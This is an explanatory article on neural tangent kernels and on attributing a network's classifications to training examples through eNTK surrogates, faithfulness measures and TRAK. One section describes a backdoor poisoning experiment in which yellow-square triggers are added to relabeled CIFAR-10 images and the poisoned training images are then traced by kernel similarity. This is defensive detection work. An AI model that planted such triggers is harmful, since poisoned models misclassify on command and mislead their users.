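# Explaining a deep network's classifications layer by layer with neural tangent kernels

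## From network gradients to a kernel that makes predictions

The neural tangent kernel (NTK) is a function that takes two inputs and returns a number measuring how similar they are according to a particular neural network. Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018) introduced it in *Neural Tangent Kernel* to study how networks change during training. They showed that, under certain conditions, a very wide network ends up making much the same predictions as an older, simpler kind of model whose output is a weighted sum over its training examples. Such a sum is useful for explaining a network's decisions because each term is the contribution of one training example.

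Suppose a network trained to read handwritten digits labels a new image as a 4. A user may ask which training images that label depends on, and which layers produced it. The first stage may have already separated the image from the 9s, or only a late stage may have done so. The NTK provides a fairly direct way to answer the first question, at least for networks that meet the theory's conditions, but the second is harder to answer.

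### Layers, logits and gradients

A fully connected network is a chain of layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, multiplies it by a matrix of weights, adds a list of offsets (the biases) and applies a fixed nonlinear function $\phi$ to every entry of the result. A common choice for $\phi$ is the ReLU, $\max(z,0)$, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones by zero. With $h^{(0)}=x$ for the input,

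$$h^{(\ell)}=\phi\left(W^{(\ell)}h^{(\ell-1)}+b^{(\ell)}\right),\quad \ell=1,\dots,L,\qquad f(x)=V h^{(L)}.$$

The $L$ layers between input and output are the hidden layers, and the width of layer $\ell$ is the number of entries in $h^{(\ell)}$. The last multiplication gives one score per class. These scores are the logits, which the classifier then turns into probabilities. A digit classifier has ten logits and picks the class with the largest.

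All the weights and biases together are the parameters, written $\theta$. Fix an input $x$ and a single logit, and ask how much that logit would change if one nudged the first parameter, then the second, and so on. The list of answers is the parameter gradient $\nabla_\theta f(x)$, with one entry for every parameter in the network. The NTK is the inner product of two such lists:

$$\Theta(x,x')=\nabla_\theta f(x)\cdot\nabla_\theta f(x')=\sum_p \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial\theta_p}\,\frac{\partial f(x')}{\partial\theta_p}.$$

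The kernel value for two inputs is large when changing the same parameters moves both outputs in the same direction. It is near zero when the outputs depend on different parameters or when the effects cancel.

The reason to care about this particular notion of similarity comes from gradient descent, the procedure that trains the network by moving the parameters a little way downhill on the error. Take one training example $x'$ with target $y'$ and error $\tfrac12(f(x')-y')^2$. A step of size $\eta$ changes the parameters by $\Delta\theta=-\eta\,(f(x')-y')\,\nabla_\theta f(x')$. To first order, the output at some other input $x$ then changes by

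$$\Delta f(x)\approx\nabla_\theta f(x)\cdot\Delta\theta=-\eta\,\bigl(f(x')-y'\bigr)\,\Theta(x,x').$$

So the NTK is the exchange rate between training on one input and changing the answer at another.

We can check this with a two-parameter network. Let $f(x)=v\max(wx,0)$ with $w=2$ and $v=3$. The gradient with respect to $(w,v)$ is $(3,2)$ at $x=1$ and $(6,4)$ at $x'=2$, so the NTK between them is $18+8=26$. The output at $x'=2$ is 12. If the target there is 11 and $\eta=0.001$, the formula predicts that the output at $x=1$ will fall by 0.026. The gradient step changes $w$ to 1.994 and $v$ to 2.996, so the output at $x=1$ falls from 6 to about 5.974, as predicted.

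### Kernels and the weighted sum

A kernel is a symmetric, positive semidefinite function $k(x,x')$ that measures the similarity of two inputs. Positive semidefinite means that for any inputs $x_i$ and any numbers $c_i$, the sum of $c_ic_jk(x_i,x_j)$ over all pairs is never negative. The NTK meets this condition because it is an inner product of gradients, so the sum equals the squared length of $\sum_i c_i\nabla_\theta f(x_i)$. For a training set of $n$ images, the Gram matrix $K$ is the $n \times n$ table of kernel values for all pairs of images.

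A kernel predictor is a model whose output is a weighted sum of kernel values between the new input and the training examples. Kernel ridge regression is the standard recipe for choosing the weights:

$$f(x)=k(x,X)\,(K+\lambda I)^{-1}\,Y.$$

Here $k(x,X)$ is a row of $n$ numbers, the similarity of the new input to each training example. $Y$ holds the training targets. For several classes, it has one column per class, with a high value in the column of the right class and a low value elsewhere. The inverse matrix corrects for similarity among the training examples. Without it, fifty near-copies of one image would count fifty times. The ridge $\lambda\ge 0$ (with $I$ the identity matrix) controls how closely the model fits the training targets. At $\lambda=0$, and with an invertible Gram matrix, it fits them exactly, while a larger $\lambda$ gives smaller weights and a looser fit.

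For example, suppose one output should be $+1$ for a 4 and $-1$ for a 9, and the training set has one image of each. Each image has similarity 1 to itself and 0.8 to the other. A new image has similarity 0.9 to the 4 and 0.7 to the 9. Adding up similarities times targets gives $0.9-0.7=0.2$, which weakly favors a 4. Using the inverse with $\lambda=0$ gives the training images weights of $5$ and $-5$, and the output becomes $4.5-3.5=1$. The weights are large because they must amplify the small difference between two similar images to fit opposite targets. With $\lambda=0.2$, the weights fall to $2.5$ and $-2.5$ and the output falls to 0.5.

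### When a network becomes a kernel predictor

The one-step calculation extends to a whole training set. Arora, Du and colleagues (2019), in *On Exact Computation with an Infinitely Wide Neural Net*, write $u(t)$ for the network's outputs on all training inputs at time $t$ and let the step size shrink towards zero. Under squared loss the outputs then follow

$$\frac{du}{dt}=-H(t)\,(u(t)-y),$$

where $H(t)$ is the Gram matrix of the NTK at that moment. This holds at any width. What makes it hard to use is that $H(t)$ depends on the parameters, which keep moving. If $H$ stood still, the equation would be the one that governs kernel regression, and one could write down the end of training without running it.

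Jacot and colleagues found conditions under which the NTK stays constant during training. Their network is fully connected, and every parameter starts as an independent draw from a standard normal distribution. Each layer divides its weighted sum by the square root of the previous layer's width, which keeps signals and gradients at a reasonable size as the network grows. Their proof takes the hidden widths to infinity one after another. In this limit, the NTK at initialization, which is random in a finite network, converges to a fixed kernel. It stays at that kernel for any finite time during training by gradient flow (gradient descent with infinitesimally small steps), provided that the size of the loss gradient with respect to the network's outputs, integrated over that time, remains bounded. Squared loss meets this condition because the error only shrinks.

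With squared loss one can also solve for where training ends. When the Gram matrix is invertible, the limiting output is

$$f_\infty(x)=k(x,X)K^{-1}Y+\Bigl(f_0(x)-k(x,X)K^{-1}f_0(X)\Bigr),$$

with the infinite-width kernel in the place of $k$. The first term is kernel ridge regression with the ridge at zero. The bracket is left over from the random function $f_0$ that the network computed before training. It vanishes at the training points, and elsewhere it differs from one random start to the next with an average of zero. An explanation that uses the weighted sum alone therefore omits a piece of any individual network's output, unless that network started near zero.

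The part of the theorem about training assumes a nonlinearity with a bounded second derivative, which excludes the ReLU because of its kink at zero. Jacot and colleagues remark that this smoothness does not seem strictly necessary, and Arora and colleagues prove a similar result for ReLU networks of large but finite width. They multiply the network's output by a small constant so that it starts near zero. With high probability, the fully trained network's prediction at a unit-length test input is then within any chosen tolerance of the kernel regression prediction. The required width is polynomial in the number of training examples, the depth and a few other quantities, but it can still be enormous.

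The ridge also corresponds to a penalty on how far the network's parameters move during training. Near its starting point $\theta_0$, a network is approximately linear in its parameters, $f(x)\approx f_0(x)+\nabla_\theta f_0(x)\cdot(\theta-\theta_0)$. If this linear model starts with an output of zero and is fitted by squared loss plus the penalty $\lambda\|\theta-\theta_0\|^2$, the solution is exactly the ridge formula, up to a constant factor in $\lambda$ that depends on how the loss is written. Alemohammad, Babaei and colleagues (2021), in *NFT-K*, train with this penalty for that reason.

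Convergence to a fixed kernel has been shown for squared loss, but most classifiers train on cross-entropy, which penalizes a low probability for the right class. Fitting the labels perfectly under cross-entropy requires infinite logits, so the parameters never converge. *Divergence of Empirical Neural Tangent Kernel in Classification Problems* (2025) shows that convergence to a fixed kernel then fails. *The Neural Tangent Kernel for Classification* (2026) recovers it for targets other than 0 and 1, such as those of label smoothing, which sets the target probability for the right class somewhat below 1.

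### Two kernels and two ways of training

The term NTK refers to two different kernels. The infinite-width NTK is the fixed kernel of the theorem. It depends only on the depth, the nonlinearity and the variance of the starting parameters, so one can compute it without building or training a network. Two networks of the same design therefore have the same infinite-width NTK, even if one was trained to classify digits and the other to detect tumours. Everything specific to the task has to enter through the training examples and their labels. The empirical NTK (eNTK) is computed from the parameters of a finite network, at initialization or after training. It varies with the random starting parameters, and after training it may reflect some of what the network learned.

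The empirical neural tangent kernel (eNTK) approaches the infinite-width kernel as the network gets wider. Jacot and colleagues compared networks of width 500 and width 10,000, with ten random starts each. The average kernel was very close at both widths, but the kernels of the narrower networks varied more around it. After 200 training steps, the narrower networks' kernels had visibly grown, while those of the wider networks had hardly changed. Lee, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models*, trained ReLU networks with three hidden layers on a tiny training set of 128 digit images. They found that the relative change in the eNTK shrank roughly in proportion to one over the width, which is faster than their theory guaranteed.

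In the lazy regime, the parameter gradients hardly change during training, so a fixed kernel describes the network throughout. Each parameter moves so little that the linear approximation from the start of training remains good at the end, although together these small changes alter the output substantially.

It is tempting to think of laziness as simply what wide networks do. Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, argue that the cause is scale. Their criterion compares two rates: training is lazy when the loss falls a lot in the time that the gradients take to change a little. For squared loss this happens when

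$$\|f_0-y\|\;\frac{\|D^2f_0\|}{\|Df_0\|^2}\ll 1,$$

where $Df_0$ and $D^2f_0$ are the first and second derivatives of the model with respect to its parameters at the start. Multiply the model's output by a large number $\alpha$, while keeping the initial output near zero, and the left side shrinks like $1/\alpha$. Almost any smooth model becomes lazy this way, at any width. Conversely, a network with one hidden layer of $m$ units becomes lazy as $m$ grows if one multiplies the sum over units by $1/\sqrt m$, but if one multiplies by $1/m$ it can keep changing its gradients however wide it gets.

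The alternative to lazy training is feature learning, in which the network's internal representations change substantially and the NTK changes with them. A hidden unit that at first responds to a random mixture of pixels may come to respond to a particular pen stroke. Bietti and Bach (2020) warn in *Deep Equals Shallow for ReLU Networks in Kernel Regimes* that the lazy regime may model this adaptation poorly. Chizat and colleagues found that standard image networks performed worse when forced to be lazy, so a practical network cannot be assumed to be lazy.

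### Computing the infinite-width kernel for ReLU networks

For ReLU networks the limiting kernel has a closed form, and it is short if one drops the biases and scales every input to length one. The kernel then depends on the inputs only through the cosine of the angle between them, $u=x\cdot x'$. Following Bietti and Bach, define

$$\kappa_0(u)=\frac{\pi-\arccos u}{\pi},\qquad \kappa_1(u)=\frac{u\,(\pi-\arccos u)+\sqrt{1-u^2}}{\pi}.$$

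Start from $\Sigma_0=\Theta_0=u$ and, for each hidden layer $\ell=1,2,\dots$, compute

$$\Sigma_\ell=\kappa_1(\Sigma_{\ell-1}),\qquad \Theta_\ell=\Theta_{\ell-1}\,\kappa_0(\Sigma_{\ell-1})+\Sigma_\ell.$$

$\Theta_\ell$ is the infinite-width NTK of a network with $\ell$ hidden layers. (Bietti and Bach count layers of weights, including the output weights, so their index is one higher.) The formulas assume initial weights that preserve the signal's average squared length from layer to layer.

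$\Sigma_\ell$ is the similarity of the two inputs as hidden layer $\ell$ represents them at random initialization. $\kappa_0$ is twice the share of ReLU units in a layer that are on for both inputs. It appears because a gradient can pass backwards only through a unit that is on. In the second formula's sum, Jacot and colleagues attribute $\Sigma_\ell$ to learning in the output weights and the other term to learning in all the weights below them.

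| Cosine $u$ | $\Sigma_1$ | $\Theta_1$ | $\Sigma_2$ | $\Theta_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| 0.5 | 0.609 | 0.942 | 0.684 | 1.351 |
| 0 | 0.318 | 0.318 | 0.494 | 0.686 |

In the first row, an input's kernel value with itself is $\ell+1$, one unit for each layer of weights. Kernels of deeper networks are therefore larger overall, which matters when comparing or adding kernels of different depths. In the last row, even perpendicular inputs have some similarity, and they have more with two hidden layers than with one.

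### What the sum explains

Write $\alpha=(K+\lambda I)^{-1}Y$ for the weights, taking one class at a time. The prediction is then

$$f(x)=\sum_{i=1}^n \alpha_i\,\Theta(x,x_i).$$

This counts as an explanation because every term belongs to one training example, which a person can inspect, and because the terms add up exactly to the output. In the small example above, the 4 contributed $+4.5$ and the 9 contributed $-3.5$, and the output is their sum. The weights are also fixed before the new input arrives, so nobody can adjust them afterwards to make a particular decision look sensible. The sum explains the kernel predictor, and it explains the network only to the extent that the two agree.

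The sum does not separate the contributions of different layers. Alemohammad and colleagues point out that the Gram matrix does not readily show which layers a network uses for a given class, and their remedy is to give each layer a separate kernel. The two-parameter network from earlier illustrates the problem. With $w=2$ and $v=3$, the NTK between the inputs 1 and 2 was 26, of which the first-layer weight $w$ supplied 18 and the output weight $v$ supplied 8. If the values are swapped, so that $w=3$ and $v=2$, the network computes the same function and has the same NTK for every pair of inputs. On any training set, the Gram matrix and the weights $\alpha_i$ are therefore also the same. But the first-layer weight now supplies 8 of the 26 and the output weight 18. To tell the two networks apart, one has to go back to the gradients and compute each layer's contribution separately before adding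 them up.

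## Attributing a decision to training examples

Dividing a decision among layers starts from the same sum over training examples, so it matters how well that sum describes a trained network. The infinite-width NTK contains nothing the network learned, so the eNTK after training is the better candidate. *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* (2026) builds its attribution method on the eNTK after training because gradients taken at the trained parameters tie the kernel to the representation the network uses.

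Engel, Wang and colleagues (2023) turned this idea into a procedure for ordinary image and language classifiers in *Faithful and Efficient Explanations for Neural Networks* (ICLR 2024). They compute a kernel from the trained network, fit a linear surrogate to the kernel values, and read off the term for each training example. Then they measure how faithfully the surrogate follows the network. This check is necessary because their networks are finite, are trained on cross-entropy and may well learn features, so no theorem guarantees that the surrogate will agree with them.

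### Computing a kernel for a network with many logits

The kernel in the previous section compared gradients of a single logit, but a classifier with $C$ classes has $C$ logits, and a training step that raises one usually moves the others too. Let $g_c(x)$ be the gradient of logit $c$ at input $x$. For each pair of inputs $x$ and $x'$, the full eNTK holds $C^2$ numbers $g_c(x)\cdot g_{c'}(x')$, one for each pair of classes. Each measures how training logit $c'$ at $x'$ would move logit $c$ at $x$. With $N$ training examples, the Gram matrix is $NC \times NC$. CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, has 50,000 training images in ten classes, so its full matrix would have 250 billion entries and fill about a terabyte at four bytes each.

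Engel and colleagues keep one number per pair of inputs instead, which cuts the table by a factor of $C^2$, to about ten gigabytes for CIFAR-10. Their preferred version is the trace kernel:

$$k_{\mathrm{tr}}(x,x')=\frac{\sum_{c} g_c(x)\cdot g_c(x')}{\sqrt{\sum_c\|g_c(x)\|^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_c\|g_c(x')\|^2}}.$$

The numerator compares each logit's gradient at one input with the same logit's gradient at the other, then sums the results. It omits comparisons between different logits. The trace kernel also gives two photographs a single similarity across all classes, even if their gradients are similar for the "cat" logit and quite different for the "truck" logit.

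The denominator applies cosine normalization, which makes the kernel the cosine of the angle between two vectors, each containing all the gradients for one input. Every input then has similarity 1 to itself, and a training image cannot dominate the sum merely because its gradients are large. However, the kernel no longer reflects how sensitive the network is at an input, because it depends only on the direction of the gradient vectors.

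A cheaper alternative is the pseudo kernel, which adds up the logits first and takes one gradient of the total:

$$k_{\mathrm{ps}}(x,x')=\frac1C\Bigl(\sum_c g_c(x)\Bigr)\cdot\Bigl(\sum_c g_c(x')\Bigr).$$

The pseudo kernel needs only one gradient per input, instead of the $C$ that the trace kernel needs. Engel and colleagues cite a bound by Mohamadi and Sutherland, under which the pseudo kernel approaches the full eNTK of a wide ReLU network at random initialization, with an error that shrinks like one over the square root of the width. After training, the pseudo kernel can fail. For example, if the second logit of a two-class network is always the negative of the first, their gradients cancel and the pseudo kernel is zero for every pair of inputs, while the trace kernel still works. The sum of the logits is also an odd quantity to differentiate, because adding the same amount to every logit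 changes the sum but not the predicted probabilities.

Both kernels still require inner products between vectors with one entry per network parameter. Random projection shortens these vectors by multiplying each gradient by a random matrix that maps it to $K$ numbers. The Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma ensures that, with high probability, inner products between the short vectors stay close to the originals. Engel and colleagues use $K=10{,}240$ throughout, which shortens the vectors by a factor of 80 for the smallest of their ten-class networks, with 820,394 parameters. The projection loses some precision, but the errors they measured were mostly small.

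Projection makes the kernels much faster to compute. On ResNet18, an 18-layer image network, the trace kernel for CIFAR-10 took 389 hours on a single A100 graphics processor. The projected trace kernel took 1.12 hours and the projected pseudo kernel 7.4 minutes. For BERT-base, a language model, the corresponding times were 1,200 hours, 22 minutes and 12 minutes. Engel and colleagues now think that their way of computing the unprojected kernel was inefficient, so the true gap is probably somewhat smaller. They recommend the projected trace kernel when the number of classes is small. The computation it needs grows in proportion to that number, so for a network with many thousands of outputs the projected pseudo kernel may be the only practical option.

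### Kernels built from activations

Other kernels compare activations, the numbers that the hidden layers pass on, instead of gradients. The last-layer kernel, also called the conjugate kernel, is the inner product $h(x)\cdot h(x')$ of the final hidden layer's activations, usually with cosine normalization. It is part of the trace kernel. If logit $c$ is $v_c\cdot h(x)$, its gradient with respect to the output weights $v_c$ is $h(x)$, so the output weights contribute $C\,h(x)\cdot h(x')$ to the trace kernel's numerator. The last-layer kernel keeps this term and drops the contribution of all earlier weights. The embedding kernel sums inner products of activations from many layers. It covers the network's whole depth but omits how later weights use those activations, and its values depend on where in the network one samples them.

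The last-layer kernel has one great attraction, which is that under the right conditions the sum over training examples is exact. *Representer Point Selection for Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (2018) exploited this five years before Engel and colleagues. Suppose that training minimizes the average cross-entropy over $N$ examples plus a penalty $\lambda\sum_c\|v_c\|^2$ on the output weights, and that it has reached a point where the gradient with respect to those weights is zero. Setting the gradient for class $c$ to zero gives

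$$\frac1N\sum_{i}(p_{ic}-y_{ic})\,h(x_i)+2\lambda v_c=0,$$

where $p_{ic}$ is the probability the network gives class $c$ on training example $i$, and $y_{ic}$ is 1 if $c$ is the right class and 0 otherwise. Solving for $v_c$ and multiplying by $h(x)$ yields

$$f_c(x)=\sum_{i}\frac{y_{ic}-p_{ic}}{2\lambda N}\;h(x_i)\cdot h(x).$$

The left side is the network's own logit, so there is no surrogate model to check for faithfulness. The weights also have a clear meaning. A training image whose label the network already predicts with near certainty has $y_{ic}-p_{ic}$ close to zero and gets almost no weight, while a hard or mislabeled image gets a lot.

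*Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021) points out that the formula requires a penalized last layer, which many networks lack, and that it depends only on the final representation. The second limitation is more serious for a layer-by-layer explanation, because training also produces the function $h$, which the formula treats as fixed. If the middle layers learned to detect wheels from a thousand pictures of wheels, the network may now classify those pictures confidently, in which case the sum gives them almost no credit.

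### Fitting the surrogate and reading off the terms

With a gradient kernel no such identity is available, so Engel and colleagues fit the weights. Their surrogate computes, for each class $c$, the logit

$$s_c(x)=\sum_{i=1}^{N}W_{ci}\,k(x,x_i)+b_c,$$

and an optimizer chooses the weights $W$ and biases $b$ to minimize cross-entropy on the network's own training set, with the true labels as targets. This is a kernel predictor like the ridge regression of the previous section, but fitted to the loss on which the networks themselves train.

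The attribution of class $c$ to training example $i$ is that example's term plus an equal share of the bias:

$$A_c(x,x_i)=W_{ci}\,k(x,x_i)+\frac{b_c}{N}.$$

The attributions sum exactly to $s_c(x)$ because the $N$ shares of $b_c/N$ add up to $b_c$. For example, if the only two training images have weights $2$ and $-1$ and similarities $0.9$ and $0.4$ to the new image, and the bias is $0.2$, the attributions are $1.8+0.1=1.9$ and $-0.4+0.1=-0.3$. Their sum is $1.6$, which matches the surrogate's logit of $1.8-0.4+0.2=1.6$. The bias is split evenly only to make the attributions sum to the logit, so its shares carry no information about either image.

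An attribution can be negative, and negative attributions contribute a lot to a decision. When Engel and colleagues attributed a confident classification of a silver car to training examples, the training cars raised the "car" logit and lowered the other nine.

In this recipe, the network influences the surrogate only through the kernel, so any agreement between the two is informative. When Engel and colleagues fitted the surrogate to the network's outputs instead of the true labels, agreement was usually worse. With the trace kernel, the rank correlation they use to measure agreement fell from 0.78 to 0.44 on ResNet18 and from 0.81 to 0.50 on BERT-base. (With the projected pseudo kernel on ResNet18, it rose from 0.41 to 0.67.) They suspect that sharing the labels makes the surrogate's optimization problem resemble the network's. Changing the targets also changes $W$, and therefore the attributions,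 so the explanation depends on the fitting recipe as well as the kernel.

### Measuring faithfulness

A perfect surrogate would give the same probabilities as the network on every input. Earlier work often checked only that the two had the same test accuracy, which is far too weak a test. Two classifiers that are each right on 93% of images can be wrong on entirely different ones, in which case they disagree on 14% of all images. Equal accuracy shows that both models learned the task, but to explain the network's decisions, the surrogate must closely match its probabilities on each image, including those where the network is uncertain or wrong.

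Engel and colleagues therefore use Kendall's rank correlation, $\tau$. They take the probability that the network gives the correct class of each test input, and the probability that the surrogate gives the same class. Then they go through all pairs of inputs. A pair is concordant if both models put the two inputs in the same order, and discordant otherwise, and

$$\tau=\frac{\text{concordant pairs}-\text{discordant pairs}}{\text{all pairs}}.$$

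Suppose the network gives four images 0.99, 0.90, 0.60 and 0.20, and the surrogate gives them 0.95, 0.97, 0.70 and 0.40. The two models order only the first two images differently, so five of the six pairs are concordant and $\tau=(5-1)/6\approx0.67$. In general, the share of concordant pairs is $(1+\tau)/2$, so a $\tau$ of 0.70 means that the surrogate orders 85% of pairs as the network does.

Engel and colleagues use a thought experiment to explain why they don't use the ordinary (Pearson) correlation. Two otherwise unrelated models are both nearly always right. Each outputs a value near 1 for one class and near 0 for the other, with a little independent noise. Their outputs form two tight clouds, at $(0,0)$ and $(1,1)$, and the Pearson correlation is close to 1 because a straight line passes through both. Kendall's $\tau$ is only 0.5. Half of all pairs have one input from each class, and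 the models order these alike. In the other half, noise determines the order, so the models agree on half of them. In total, 75% of pairs are concordant and 25% are discordant, which gives $\tau = 0.75 - 0.25 = 0.5$. When the compared outputs cluster near 0 and 1, a $\tau$ of 0.5 may therefore only reflect that both models classify well, so it should not be read as halfway to a perfect match.

Two other limits affect what a high $\tau$ can support. It is computed from one probability per input and ignores how the models spread the rest over the wrong classes. Engel and colleagues therefore also measure how often both models choose the same wrong class, as a share of the test inputs that at least one of them gets wrong. $\tau$ also depends only on order, so a surrogate could output 0.6 wherever the network outputs 0.99 and still score a perfect 1. Engel and colleagues deal with this by fitting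 an increasing curve, often S-shaped, that converts the surrogate's outputs into the network's. This recovers the network's numbers well in many cases, but if the curve is nonlinear, the attributions add up to the surrogate's logit and not to the converted output.

### How closely the surrogates follow their networks

Using the trace kernel, Engel and colleagues found $\tau$ between 0.70 and 0.88 for eight combinations of network and dataset. The highest value, 0.88, came from small image networks that distinguished two kinds of clothing, and the lowest, 0.70, came from MobileNetV2, a compact network for CIFAR-10. ResNet18 scored 0.78 and the deeper ResNet34 scored 0.79. BERT-base, trained further to judge whether English sentences are grammatical, scored about 0.8. The surrogates' accuracy was within 2.2 percentage points of the networks' in every case. The figures for the two-class image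 tasks are each averages over 100 separately trained networks, but those for the three large image networks each come from a single network.

On ResNet18 and BERT-base they also compared six kernels:

| Kernel | ResNet18: $\tau$ | ResNet18: accuracy gap (points) | ResNet18: shared errors | BERT-base: $\tau$ | BERT-base: shared errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trace | 0.776 | −0.30 | 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.67 |
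| Trace, not normalized | 0.658 | −0.52 | 0.65 | 0.5 | 0.71 |
| Projected trace | 0.737 | −0.20 | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| Projected pseudo | 0.407 | −0.30 | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.86 |
| Embedding | 0.768 | −0.32 | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.86 |
| Last-layer | 0.630 | −0.20 | 0.73 | 0.52 | 0.91 |

The ResNet18 columns support the warning against judging surrogates by accuracy alone. All six surrogates come within about half a percentage point of the network's accuracy, but their correlations with the network range from 0.41 to 0.78.

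The trace kernel has the highest $\tau$ on both networks, and projecting it lowers $\tau$ only slightly. Normalization helps a great deal. The case for gradients over activations is less clear, because on ResNet18 the embedding kernel does practically as well without using gradients. The best kernel also depends on the measure. On BERT-base, the last-layer kernel shares the most errors with the network (0.91), but its $\tau$ of 0.52 is nearly the lowest. Engel and colleagues concede that the shared-error measure makes the choice of kernel less clear. On this evidence, the trace kernel is a reasonable default, but it has not been shown to be the best.

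They also found a setting where the agreement breaks down. They trained small networks to distinguish handwritten 1s from 7s, built support vector machines (another kind of kernel predictor) on the networks' eNTKs, and attacked both with small changes to the images designed to cause errors. The kernel models were much more vulnerable than the networks they came from. A surrogate that matches its network on ordinary test images may therefore disagree with it on unusual ones, which are often the ones people want explained.

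### Tracing poisoned images

Training-data attribution can be used to find the source of tampering. Engel and colleagues added a yellow square to a tenth of the CIFAR-10 training images and relabeled those images as deer. A network trained on this set classifies nearly any test image with a yellow square as a deer. For each test image, they then found the five most similar training images under a given kernel, and flagged the test image as poisoned if three of the five had the square.

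With the trace kernel, the method caught all the poisoned images, and 99.99% of the images it flagged were poisoned. The other gradient kernels and the embedding kernel did about as well. Only the last-layer kernel failed, catching about half of the poisoned images and raising many false alarms, perhaps because the network represents a poisoned frog and a genuine deer almost identically by the final layer.

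The correlations, however, were lower than in the other experiments. The trace kernel's surrogate reached a $\tau$ of 0.64 on clean test images and 0.57 on poisoned ones, compared with 0.34 and 0.13 for the unnormalized trace kernel. The projected pseudo kernel did better on poisoned images than on clean ones, with a $\tau$ of 0.55 on clean images and 0.67 on poisoned ones, the highest of any kernel on those images.

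The unnormalized kernel identified poisoned images almost without error, even though its surrogate's outputs barely tracked the network's on those same images. This is possible because the tracing test doesn't use the surrogate; it ranks training images by similarity and ignores the weights $W$. A network that has learned to respond to yellow squares will have similar gradients on images that contain them, and most gradient kernels will detect that similarity. Success at tracing is therefore good evidence that the kernel reflects a feature the network uses, but it does not validate the attributions, which also depend on $W$.

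### Many small contributions

Engel and colleagues conclude that it can be misleading to attribute a classification to a short list of training images, such as five that made the network call an image a dog. When they plotted the attributions for individual CIFAR-10 images, no small group of training images ever dominated. The average contribution of training images in the predicted class always lay inside the middle half of that class's distribution, so it reflected the typical training image rather than a few extreme ones.

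The training examples with the most influence on a decision can still account for little of it. Suppose, using invented but plausible numbers, that the "dog" logit is 5 and comes from 5,000 training dogs that contribute 0.001 each on average. If the top five contribute 0.01 each, each is ten times as influential as the average dog, but together they supply only 0.05, or 1% of the logit. A user who sees only those five will attribute the decision to five particular dogs, when it rests on a broad resemblance to dogs in general.

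ResNet18 and its surrogate both misclassified a photograph of an inflatable boat as a frog. The largest positive contributions came from training images of cats and went to the "cat" logit, but training images of other classes lowered that logit so much that "frog" ended up ahead. No selection of top-ranked frog images would show that this evidence against "cat" decided the classification.

How much this pattern reflects the network itself is debatable. Engel and colleagues believe that it results from cosine normalization, which evens out the training examples' contributions, and the pattern differed between the normalized and unnormalized versions of every kernel. The normalized surrogates were also more faithful to the network, so their attributions deserve more trust, but another kind of surrogate might well give sparse attributions. Engel and colleagues suggest a nearest-neighbor model,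 whose predictions depend on only a few examples.

A display of five images should at least give the share of the logit they account for, and preferably the distribution for each class as well. It should also state how the images are ranked. Engel and colleagues show the most *similar* training images, but a similar image may have a small or negative weight. When the network misclassified a bird on a slanting wire as a plane, many of the most similar images also had a strong diagonal. The diagonal may have influenced the classification, but Engel and colleagues acknowledge that such readings are open to interpretation, and they did not test whether any of these displays help people.

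### What retraining would do

A training image's contribution to a decision can differ greatly from the amount the decision would change without that image, even for a pure kernel predictor. Most people will assume the two are equal. In the earlier example with one 4 and one 9, the 4 contributed $+4.5$, the 9 contributed $-3.5$, and the output was 1. Deleting the 9 and refitting leaves a single weight of 1 and an output of 0.9, a change of only $0.1$. Deleting the 4 instead moves the output from 1 to $-0.7$, a change of $1.7$ rather than $4.5$. The contributions correctly describe how the fitted model arrived at its output, but they don't measure the effect of a deletion, because the other weights adjust when an example is removed.

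High faithfulness, as measured by Kendall's $\tau$, does not settle the matter either, since it compares the surrogate with one network trained on one dataset. The direct test is to remove data and retrain. Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023), in *TRAK*, made this into a standard test, the linear datamodeling score. For CIFAR-10, they drew 100 random halves of the training set, trained five networks on each half, and averaged the five outputs on a test image to reduce the effect of randomness in training. They then predicted the output for each half by adding up the attribution scores of the training images it contained. The score is Spearman's rank correlation between the 100 predictions and the 100 measured outputs, averaged over 2,000 test images. A score of 1 would mean that the attributions rank the halves perfectly for every test image.

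Park and colleagues designed their own method, TRAK, to do well on this test. It starts from the same place as the surrogates above, with randomly projected gradients of the trained network. Let $\phi(x)$ be the projected gradient at $x$, and $\Phi$ the matrix whose rows are the projected gradients $\phi_i$ of the training examples. The score of example $i$ is

$$\phi(x)^{\top}(\Phi^{\top}\Phi)^{-1}\phi_i\,(1-p_i),$$

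where $p_i$ is the probability the network gives the correct class on that example. This is a simplified version of a classical formula that estimates how the output of a logistic regression would change if one left out an example. The inverse matrix discounts examples that resemble many others, and the factor $1-p_i$ plays the same role as $y_{ic}-p_{ic}$ in Representer Points. TRAK then averages over several networks trained on random parts of the data and sets small scores to zero.

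The method takes gradients of $\log\bigl(p/(1-p)\bigr)$, where $p$ is the probability of the correct class, so for multi-class problems it needs the label of the image it explains. The surrogates of Engel and colleagues do not need this label, so they can be used to explain decisions about new, unlabeled inputs. However, Engel and colleagues did not test their attributions by retraining, so it is unknown how well the attributions would predict the effect of removing training data.

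On CIFAR-10, TRAK scored 0.355 when Park and colleagues used 100 independently trained networks, and 0.329 when they used 100 checkpoints from various stages of only five training runs. These scores were far higher than those of older methods that used similar compute, but still well below the maximum of 1.

They also trained a language model, mT5-small, on short texts that express facts, and then removed the texts most relevant to certain questions, as chosen in three ways. Removing the texts labeled in the dataset as expressing the right fact lowered the model's accuracy on those questions by 12%. Removing the texts that a keyword search ranked highest lowered it by 10%. Removing the texts TRAK chose lowered it by 34%, although TRAK was much worse than the keyword search at finding texts that state the fact. The model had apparently learned much of what it needed from texts that don't state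 the fact, for instance by combining two facts or picking up on a grammatical pattern.

TRAK sets its small scores to zero because earlier retraining experiments had found that each prediction depends on few training examples. That can still be consistent with the finding that many small contributions together determine the decision. If 5,000 dog images each contribute a little, retraining without any one of them changes almost nothing because the others compensate. A lone near-duplicate of the test image may be much harder to replace. Both findings also partly reflect the methods used, since cosine normalization spreads contributions out and the fit in the retraining experiments included a penalty that pushes small scores to zero.

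### Later results on the retraining test

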